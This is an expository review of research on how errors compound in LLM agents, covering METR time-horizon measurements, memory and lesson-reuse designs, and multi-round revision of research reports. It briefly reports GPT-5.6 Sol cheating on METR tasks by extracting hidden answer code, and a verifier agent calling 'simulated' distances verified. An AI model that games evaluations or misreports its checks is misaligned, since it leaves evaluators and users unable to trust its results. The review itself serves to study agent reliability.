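*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for errors that cause more errors. It starts from the chance of an error when everything so far has been correct, and adds a constant c times the sum of the error probabilities at all earlier steps. If the starting chance is the same throughout, the chance of an error at step t is

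starting chance × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

If the chance of error starts at 1% and c = 0.05, it reaches about 11% by step 50. The paper offers this only as an approximation and does not estimate c from data.

Sinha and colleagues tested for such an effect with a task whose steps never get harder. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model already had the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The main tests used open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

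All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% per turn or lower to produce that result, so accuracy must have fallen after the near-perfect start. Carrying forward a wrong total does not explain the fall, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

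Accuracy might have fallen only because the text grew longer. To separate the effect of length from that of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length explained some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

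Larger models completed more turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but less accurate when it contained errors. Reasoning before each answer made more difference than size. The accuracy of Qwen3's "thinking" versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

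Sinha and colleagues also looked for the longest list of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If accuracy followed p^n, these lengths would correspond to error rates of about 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,900 and 1 in 540 per step. All three models date from 2025 and have newer successors.

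This is strong evidence that the models' errors were not independent. It is less clear that reasoning would protect a search agent in the same way, because the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers, while a search agent has to use its earlier notes to write the brief. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent tests, including GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

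### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known data on how success falls as tasks get longer. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not failed so far, its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same at every point in the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

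This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, so the task length an agent can complete at one success rate determines the length at any other. The length it completes 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the length it completes half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For 99% reliability the ratio is 1 to 69, so an agent with a one-hour half-life would be that reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less.

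Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. He compared the curves only by eye. People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%.

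Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = exp(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew the constant-hazard model. The ratio of the 80% length to the 50% length is 0.24 with k = 0.8, close to the measured 0.25, and 0.15 with k = 0.6.

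The Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven models. The two curves differ greatly at high reliability. According to Ord, the task length at which agents are predicted to succeed 99% of the time is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. The data are not enough to determine which curve is right, so nobody knows how long a task these agents can complete with 99% reliability.

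The average hazard can also fall without the agent becoming safer as it works. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant failure rate of 1% per minute and half have a constant rate of 10%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed on most of the hard tasks, so most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks and the average hazard is 1.6%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it is general, and that a curve like METR's can arise from hazards that are constant or even rising within each task.

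METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would succeed in all six runs on only 1.6% of tasks.

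Repeated runs of the same task also allow a better test of whether the hazard within a task is constant. If it is, succeeding in both of two runs of a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding in one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. Succeeding in both short runs is less likely than succeeding in the long one if the hazard falls, because the second hour of the long task is then safer than the first, and more likely if the hazard rises.

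Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older set of tasks, comparing runs started at different times suggested a rising hazard. In the newer set, Zhao could make this comparison for only five of the strongest models, and three showed the same result. That evidence disappeared when Zhao restricted the newer set to tasks that METR had timed with people.

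Compounding errors would produce a rising hazard, but the hazard could also rise because tasks become harder for an agent faster than they become longer for a person. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, which METR's data cannot confirm. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and code. It gives good reason to doubt that hazards fall within a task, but only weak evidence that they rise.

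### Where METR's measurements stand

METR defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which METR's curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR warns that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work on its own. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors said that many people overstate its precision.

The longest horizons are especially uncertain. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Since May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. When an agent solves most of the long tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies near or beyond the end of the data. A few tasks, or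 a small change in the statistics, can then change the estimate greatly. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

Cheating makes the estimates even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

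On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's new suite includes much longer tasks. He also gives second-hand figures, citing The Information, of about a work week for the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 months for the doubling time.

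Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons of this kind overstate what agents can do in real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

METR's suite consists mainly of software tasks, so success on it may be a poor guide to a search agent's errors. An agent that writes faulty code can run it and see it fail, but it gets no error message when a brief leaves out the words "inside the zones".

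### What the exponential argument proves

Yann LeCun has used the p^n formula to argue that language models cannot produce long, correct outputs. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a short analysis published at Stanford, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions. If every step has at least some fixed chance of an error that is never repaired, and every such error is fatal, a long enough run will almost certainly fail. This is true of any system with such errors, not just language models.

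The formula cannot show whether a particular agent has a fixed chance of unrepaired error at each step, or how large that chance is. At 1 in 100, half of all runs fail by step 69, but at 1 in 100,000 this takes about 69,000 steps. Miranda's rival hypothesis, the chain with repair, may describe systems that include a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof and lets the model try again after an error. If so, the important comparison is between language models with and without a verifier.

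Miranda proposes to test this by checking which formula better fits how success falls with length, but reports no data. A better fit for the chain would not prove that repair had occurred, because Zhao's result shows that a mixture of easy and hard problems also makes success fall more slowly than p^n, even if the system never repairs anything. A more direct test would be to plant a known error partway through a run and record whether the agent corrects it, ignores it or builds on it.

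## How an early error survives in context and memory

An agent can repair an error only if something prompts it to revisit that error. A search agent works mostly from its notes, so if a note is wrong, the agent bases later steps on a mistake that looks like a finding. The mistake may also make new ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found with running totals.

### From a misread page to a tidy citation

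Suppose the official's agent leaves the words "inside the zones" out of its notes on the study of 113 London schemes. The title in the search results, *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London reduce road traffic injuries*, doesn't include that restriction either, so the agent opens the page expecting a general result. Reading the paper could correct that expectation, because it also reports no clear change on the boundary roads.

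The agent then writes the note "113 London schemes cut road injuries by 35%". The error is easiest to catch at this point because the page is still in the agent's context. The agent would only have to compare the note with the passage and check which injuries fell by 35%.

Next, an aggregator merges this note with others into a summary. The missing words aren't in any of the notes, so the aggregator could recover them only by following the source identifier back to the paper.

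The summary also shapes later searches. A query such as "35% fall in road injuries low traffic neighbourhoods" is likely to bring up news articles that repeat the figure and look like independent confirmation, though they all rest on the same paper. A query about boundary roads would bring up contrary evidence, and the official prompted such a query in round one. With both results in the same draft, the agent could have noticed that injuries across the whole area can't have fallen by 35% if they hardly changed on the main roads, but it just added the second result below the first.

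In the finished brief, the citation would pass an automated check that the cited page contains "35%". Finding the error would require comparing the whole sentence with the passage.

### What happened in 95 failed runs

The agent in this example has contrary evidence twice and doesn't use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in most of the 95 failed runs they examined. The runs came from multi-agent systems, in which several model instances divide the work. All but seven were from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions.

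For each run, the study identified the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. In the Who&When runs, half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. The most common kind, in 42% of all 95 runs, was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented a fact or a result. Misread or dropped observations, like the one in the official's brief, accounted for 11%, or ten runs. These took a median of 8.5 steps to reach the final output, compared with 5 for inventions, but ten runs is a small sample.

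In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent mentioned the evidence but carried on anyway. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Together, these two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs.

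An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents usually responded to problems by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they exclude any run in which the agent noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. They therefore don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. The study also recorded only errors that survived to cause the failure, so its finding that no response removed the error follows largely from that definition. Agents in these runs did repair other errors. The study does show that many failures were avoidable with information the agents already had.

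### How far to trust the labels

Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields under written rules, citing a step or line for every event it located. A program checked that each record used the permitted terms, but Wang, Wen and colleagues have no figure for how often human annotators would agree with Claude.

The closest thing to a human check comes from Who&When, in which people marked the step whose correction would have prevented each failure. Without using these labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. It placed the start earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. The two can differ because an error may enter a plan well before an agent acts on it. In most of the 11 runs where Claude's starting point came after the label, people had marked a real error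 that the agents went on to repair.

The 59% figure makes the comparison look stronger than it is, because many runs were only about nine steps long and labels could easily fall close together by chance. In the longer runs, agreement within one step was 45%. More importantly, the human labels cover only the location of the error. The study's main findings depend on Claude's judgements about contrary evidence and failed responses, which nobody checked against human judgements.

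A text search also found that the model provider's content filter stopped the agent directing the others in 26 of the 58 long runs in Who&When. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. These runs would therefore have failed whatever the agents had concluded.

### Which checks would have reached the errors

Claude also judged which controls could have detected and responded to each error. The table lists the main ones, with invented examples for the official's brief.

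| Control | Example | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | A second model compares the headline with the paper, including passages the agent left unused | 74% | 11 |
| Task contract | The agent fixes at the start which streets each claim must cover | 67% | 17 |
| Fresh check of a belief | The agent reopens the paper before it calculates avoided injuries | 43% | 17 |
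| Stall rule | The system stops an agent that keeps repeating a search | 40% | 14 |
| Provenance rule | The system refuses to store a claim without a source | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | The official reads the paper before using the figure | 33% | 0 |

The provenance rule was most often the best fit because it would have blocked invented facts. It would not have helped the official, whose false headline had a genuine source. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 other runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

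These are judgements about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The high figure for independent judges needs particular caution. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which a planner divides the work among specialist agents and a verifier accepts or rejects each result. With the three strongest models tested, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers. The specialists returned condensed results, so the verifier may never have seen the evidence that those answers were wrong. A judge needs access to what the agent read and what it left out, and may still miss the error.

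### How failures change as tasks get longer

The official's task grew with each round, which gave the first error more later work to affect. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues studied the effect of lengthening tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, all from 2025, on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

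As additions accumulated, success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks.

A language model sorted the failures into seven types, and one run could show several. Four types also occur in short tasks: trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions and poor planning. The other three mostly appear in long ones:

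- *History error accumulation* occurs when later work builds on an earlier mistake. An agent forgets to exclude deleted records from an intermediate table, for example, and every later analysis uses that table.
- *Catastrophic forgetting* occurs when an agent stops following an earlier instruction. In one example, a shopping agent starts with a "new only" filter and later puts a renewed item in the cart, although the instruction is still in its context.
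- *Memory limitation* occurs when the information itself is gone. An agent scrolling through a list of programmers loses the earlier entries because the history no longer fits in its context window.

The official's headline is an example of the first type. More storage would help only with the third. When an agent overlooks an instruction in its context, the system needs to repeat that instruction at the right moment.

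Wang, Bai and colleagues report that planning and memory failures become the most common kinds as tasks get longer. Their overall figures pool tasks of all lengths, so they can't show this shift. In those figures, 72.5% of failures arose during the work, from problems with the environment, instructions or planning, or from accumulated errors. The other 27.5% came from memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions.

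People checked these labels more than those in the study of 95 runs, but only for 40 failures. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed with one human at 0.84. So the model could reproduce one person's labels, but people often disagreed about why a run had failed.

### What a compressed history keeps and loses

Many systems use compaction, which replaces an agent's growing history with a shorter summary so that long runs fit in the context window. Sourati and colleagues tested it with seven models on 1,514 tasks that required agents to combine files, databases, documents and web pages. After every step, the model rewrote a working memory that held the goal, the finished work, computed values with their evidence, and any open questions. Prompts stayed at about three times their initial size instead of growing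 to 14 times.

On DataClaw, a set of questions about company data, most models kept between 92% and 100% of computed values after each rewrite. This measure counts only values, so a summary that kept "35%" but dropped "inside the zones" would still score 100%.

Repetition was a bigger problem. On DataClaw, GPT-5.5 made at least 100 model calls in 42% of its runs with compaction and in none without it. In one case, it had recorded its answer by the ninth call but kept verifying it for about 300 more actions. In 81% of their repeated actions, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were checking a value that was still in memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash mostly repeated actions to recover something that a rewrite had dropped.

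Averaged over all tasks, compaction changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points for any group of models. The average hides large differences:

- GPT-5.4 gained 14.7 points on DataClaw when it worked as a single agent.
- Gemini and GLM lost 8 points on short tasks, where there was little to compress.
- In runs whose full history exceeded 60,000 tokens per call, compaction halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 5.0).

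Compaction is most clearly useful when part of the history would otherwise be cut off. On one set of questions, compaction raised GLM's score by 7.1 points in runs whose history had overflowed its context window and by 0.9 points in other runs, though the difference was not statistically significant.

An accurate summary can also do harm. In a separate test, Sourati and colleagues gave the agents a prewritten description of the data and told them to verify it. Opus 5.5 stopped using its tools in 73 runs where it had used them before, and started using them in only 11. Across the three strongest models, accuracy fell from 68% to 31% in the runs where the agent stopped checking. In a sample of 100 answers by these models that went from right to wrong, the description had misled the agent in only two, while the agent had stopped checking in 25.

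For example, a description may correctly state that a sales table lists a price for each product but omit that the table also has a column of discounted prices. An agent that trusts the description may never open the table and find that column. The agent's own notes could have the same effect. The note "Low-traffic zones cut injuries by 35%" looks complete, so the agent has no reason to reopen the paper it came from.

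### How past runs become lessons

Memory across sessions can carry such a note into next month's work. Some systems store more than notes about the user. They also try to learn from experience without retraining the model, in a cycle that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) examine in *More Memory, Worse Agents*:

1. After a task, the system saves a record of what the agent did, what it observed and whether it succeeded.
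2. A language model reads one or more records and writes a lesson, such as a rule or a reusable procedure.
3. When a new task arrives, the system finds similar past tasks and adds their records or lessons to the prompt.
4. The agent does the task, and the system saves a new record.

Suppose the official's session had ended after round three, before anyone noticed the wrong estimate. The system might store the lesson "To estimate avoided injuries, take 35% of the city's total". A month later, the official asks about another district. The agent follows the lesson and repeats the mistake of multiplying the city-wide total by 35%. A model then writes a second lesson from the record of this session, "Apply the published reduction to all injuries in the city".

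Someone could now delete the first lesson, and even the record of the first run, without removing the error. The second lesson is a separate entry, and the second run's record could give rise to a third. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. They break down the chance that it happens in one round of lesson-writing into three factors:

chance of storing a flawed lesson in this way = q × α × η

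Here q is the chance that the model draws on runs in which a flawed lesson was present, α is the chance that it then writes a flawed lesson, and η is the chance that the system stores it. Multiplying them gives the chance that all three happen in one round, which is 10% if the values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. A system can break the cycle by leaving out all affected runs, which makes q zero, or by rejecting every flawed lesson, which makes η zero. The formula describes only one round and doesn't imply that errors multiply over time.

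### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, which stores records of past tasks but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the system retrieves up to five records of similar tasks and uses them in one of four ways. It can show them to the agent directly, extract useful actions from successes, derive a broader strategy from successes, or write warnings based on failures. When the task ends, it discards any guidance it wrote.

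The system chooses among the four options based on how well each worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call that guidance requires. It also gives a bonus to options it has tried less often, so this is another bandit problem. In an example set in a simulated kitchen, the agent has to heat an egg. An earlier run failed because the agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, so the system writes a warning telling the agent not to heat an object it isn't holding.

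The October experiments used three open-weight models on text simulations of household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science (ScienceWorld). Each system went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then was tested on new tasks with its memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set, the agents succeeded on about 41% of tasks with no memory, 49% with stored lessons and 53.5% with stored records. Combining records and lessons lowered success to 49.3%. Anti-Persistence reached 59.9% and used the fewest model calls on average of the four memory designs.

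A more direct test varied only what happened to the guidance after it was used. The table shows success on new tasks, along with a memoryless agent's result for comparison.

| Model and task set | No memory | Guidance stored for later tasks | Guidance discarded (Anti-Persistence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
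| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Llama gained essentially nothing from memory when the system stored its guidance. Qwen, which performed better than Llama without memory, gained a lot whether or not the guidance was stored, so stored lessons are not always harmful. Each figure averages only three repetitions, but the direction was the same in all four cases.

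The results support discarding lessons in these settings, but they don't show that error reproduction caused the damage. Stored lessons could also hurt because agents reuse them directly in tasks they don't suit, or because they take up space in the prompt. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou looked for reproduction by flagging a lesson if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. Lessons with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often in most of six settings, with a largest gap of 55 points. But a lesson may be flagged only because agents retrieve it for hard tasks. The analysis also omits the number of lessons in each group, and nobody has verified its totals against the detailed logs.

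### When a stored lesson helps

Correct lessons can be worth keeping. In a small test on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, Qwen completed 23% of the tasks without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. Compared with having no lessons, that is about five more tasks with correct lessons and one fewer with wrong ones. The test measured only the immediate effect, because the agents could not write new lessons from the results.

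Success with stored lessons on WebShop also rose, from 38.7% to 46.0%, when GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson before it was stored. But adding a fixed set of screened lessons to Anti-Persistence reduced its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. A lesson that passes screening can still be wrong for the next task, whereas guidance written from records can take that task into account.

An error can still survive under Anti-Persistence. If discarded guidance led the agent to act wrongly, the action stays in the record and can influence later guidance. In the experiments, the simulated environment determined whether each run had succeeded, so the system could imitate the successful runs and treat the failed ones as warnings. The official's brief provides no such test, which is also a problem for ITER's filter on correct answers. If the official thanks the agent for the wrong estimate, the system may record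 the run as a success.

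## Revising an answer over several rounds of feedback

A user's correction gives an agent another chance to find an error it overlooked. But research agents often respond to a comment by rewriting the whole report, and the rewrite can lose passages that were already right. Another round of feedback therefore may not improve the report overall, even if the agent fixes the error.

### What one request does to the rest of the report

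*Beyond Single-shot Writing* measured gains and losses separately, with a test called MR DRE. Five research agents from 2025 wrote reports on 266 questions. The agents were OpenAI's o4-mini deep research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research (running on small GPT-4.1 models) and the open-weight agents Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. Each question came with a checklist from experts, averaging 13 to 26 items depending on the question set. GPT-4.1-mini scored each item 1 if the report covered it, 0.5 if it covered it partly and 0 if it left it out. Coverage is the average of these scores, with important items counting for more.

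A simulated user then sent one of three kinds of message:

- *Content feedback* asked for one item that the report had not fully covered.
- *Format feedback* asked for a change in presentation, such as a summary at the top.
- *Self-reflection* only told the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

For content feedback, the incorporation rate is the share of requested items that the new version covers fully. The break rate is the share of items at least partly covered in the old version that score lower in the new one. Suppose the official's brief should make ten equally important points but makes only six. The official asks for one of the missing four, and the agent adds it but drops two of the original six. The incorporation rate is 100%, the break rate is 33%, and coverage falls from 60% to 50%.

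The agents' first revisions followed this pattern.

| Agent | Incorporation rate, content feedback | Break rate, content feedback | Break rate, format feedback | Break rate, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini deep research | 94% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 93% | 34% | 28% | 21% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93% | 39% | 24% | 9% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90% | 32% | 23% | 10% |
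| DR Tulu | 90% | 24% | 14% | 11% |

Each agent damaged an average of between 16% and 28% of the items it had covered, across the three kinds of feedback. After content feedback, coverage fell significantly for four of the five agents, by as much as 11.5 percentage points on one question set. DR Tulu's coverage barely changed.

Format feedback lowered every agent's coverage on every question set, though it should not have affected coverage. In one case, the simulated user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir, and the new version left out a paragraph.

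Two of the researchers checked 30 items that GPT-4.1-mini had marked as damaged. They agreed with about 96% of its scores for the versions before and after revision, so most of the reported damage was probably real. Because they checked only items marked as damaged, they could not tell how much damage GPT-4.1-mini had missed.

Asking for several missing items in one message worked better than asking for one. The agents still added most of what the user requested, broke less of the rest of the answer, and produced final answers with higher coverage. The official would probably do better to collect comments and send them together, although some questions only occur to a reader after seeing the previous answer.

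### Citations and earlier fixes

Revision also weakened the citations. MR DRE measures citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that their sources support. For OpenAI's agent, this share started between 64% and 80%, depending on the question set, and fell by 10 to 17 points after content feedback. DR Tulu lost only 4 to 6 points. (Tongyi's agent doesn't produce citations, so this measure doesn't apply to it.)

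The worst case was Sonar after self-reflection, when 68% of its revised reports had no citations left and faithfulness fell by up to 67 points. The drop came more from missing sources than from new false claims, but a reader can't check a claim without its source. LangChain's agent responded to the same self-reflection message by adding about 11 claims per report, but cited sources supported fewer than two of them.

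*Beyond Single-shot Writing* then tested the agents on 75 of the questions over three rounds of content feedback. Three agents gradually improved, while Tongyi and Sonar made little progress or got worse. By the fourth version, coverage was between 9 points (OpenAI) and 26 points (Sonar) below what it would have been if the agent had added every requested item without damaging anything.

Some of the losses were items that the user had specifically asked for in an earlier round. Sonar's second version satisfied 90% of requests, but its fourth version satisfied only 66% of all requests made up to that point. A rough calculation suggests that these fixes were about as fragile as the rest of the report. Suppose Sonar satisfies 90% of new requests and loses 34% of its existing content in every round, which is its break rate in the table. With one request per round, the share still satisfied after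 three rounds would be

0.9 × (1 + 0.66 + 0.66²) ÷ 3 = 63%

This is close to the measured 66%. Sonar had every earlier draft and comment in its input but still failed to follow the requests, like the shopping agent that dropped its "new only" filter.

### Edit plans and a separate reviser

If the damage comes from rewriting too much, telling the agent exactly what to change might prevent it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* tested two ways of doing this. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the user's comment into a list of local edits and added an instruction to change nothing else. In the other, Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model that follows instructions well, made the revision instead of the research agent. It could search the web up to ten times.

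The table shows the results of one round of content feedback on the same 75 questions. The changes are in percentage points relative to the first report.

| Agent and method | Break rate | Change in coverage | Change in citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary revision | 30% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 11% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
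| DR Tulu, ordinary revision | 26% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 10% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

The edit plan nearly halved the break rate and the reviser cut it by almost two-thirds, so much of the damage was avoidable without retraining the research agent. But the reviser made citations worse in both cases, and the edit plan improved them only for DR Tulu. An official who has to defend every number might prefer the shorter report with better citations. With format feedback, both methods reduced the break rate only slightly.

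A stronger model may not solve the problem either. In a test on only ten reports, OpenAI's larger o3-deep-research broke 19% of covered items after content feedback, and its coverage fell by 11 points. None of the agents in these tests uses a current frontier model.

### Feedback on the research instead of the text

The official could also comment on how the agent did its research. For example, "You relied on news summaries, so look in the original studies for effects outside the zones" points to a weakness that may have caused several omissions, whereas "Add the result for boundary roads" requests only one item.

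*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, from June 2026, tested this second kind of comment. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each wrote reports on 50 complex tasks using the LangChain framework, and GPT-5.2 graded the reports against 1,998 criteria in total. GPT-4.1 wrote the feedback by looking for patterns in what a report had got right and wrong. For example, if a report covered a topic broadly but missed most of its details, the feedback asked for deeper research on that topic. Each message covered two or three such themes and left the agent to find the evidence.

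The table gives the weighted score out of 100. The self-reflection column shows a separate revision of the same first report.

| Model | First report | After self-reflection | After one round of process-level feedback | After a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

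The first round of feedback raised scores by about 8 to 15 points. The second raised DeepSeek's score by 4.0 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 1.3, but lowered GPT-4.1's by 5.0.

The first round worked especially well on a report about detecting deepfakes. The feedback asked for specific detection methods, the text of the relevant laws, and figures on how detectors perform outside the lab. GPT-4.1 found all three, and its score rose from 50 to 79, although the rewrite lost a statistic about harm to women.

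An agent's score on a financial analysis of the exchange operator CME Group fell from 14 to 10 after feedback. The agent needed quarterly cash flows from official filings but reported that one of them was unavailable, so every calculation that depended on it failed. In revising the answer, the agent also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and left a $500 million debt out of the list.

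These first-round gains differ sharply from MR DRE's results, although both studies used LangChain's framework. In MR DRE, the LangChain agent ran mostly on GPT-4.1-mini, and content feedback lowered its coverage by 5 to 12 points, whereas process-level feedback in the other study raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 15. One reason may be that a single narrow request can gain only one item while putting the whole report at risk, whereas a comment on the research can help with many items. But the tasks and grading also differed, and nobody has compared the two kinds of feedback directly. In both studies, the feedback was based on the grading criteria, which a real user would not have.

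### Why the second round helped only some models

DeepSeek did better in the second round mainly because it lost a smaller share of the criteria it had already met: 9%, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1-mini and 24% for GPT-4.1. It also gained 32% of the criteria it had not yet met, compared with 27% for the two GPT models.

In this set-up, every model had to rewrite the report from scratch, but DeepSeek reused more of its previous version. It kept 54% of its cited web addresses and 27% of its five-word sequences. GPT-4.1 kept 27% of the addresses and under 2% of the sequences, so it had to rediscover nearly everything it had already got right. DeepSeek's approach used a lot of input, about four million tokens per task by the second revision. With only three models, it is unclear whether reusing text caused DeepSeek's lower losses or whether some other difference did.

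For GPT-4.1, the tasks that improved in the second round had an average score of 45 beforehand, compared with 66 for the others. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* interprets this as a sign that further revision helps mainly when a report still has much to gain. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. If an unusually good or poor draft is partly due to luck, a nearly complete rewrite will tend to score closer to the average. Either way, asking for another full rewrite of a good report is risky.

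### Why asking the agent to reflect achieved little

Self-reflection changed scores by between −0.5 and +2.4 points. The models searched more than they had for the first report, but they did not direct the extra searches at the right gaps. After revising, GPT-4.1 met 15.6% of the criteria it had previously missed but failed 14.7% of those it had previously met. DeepSeek met 199 criteria it had previously missed and failed 198 it had previously met.

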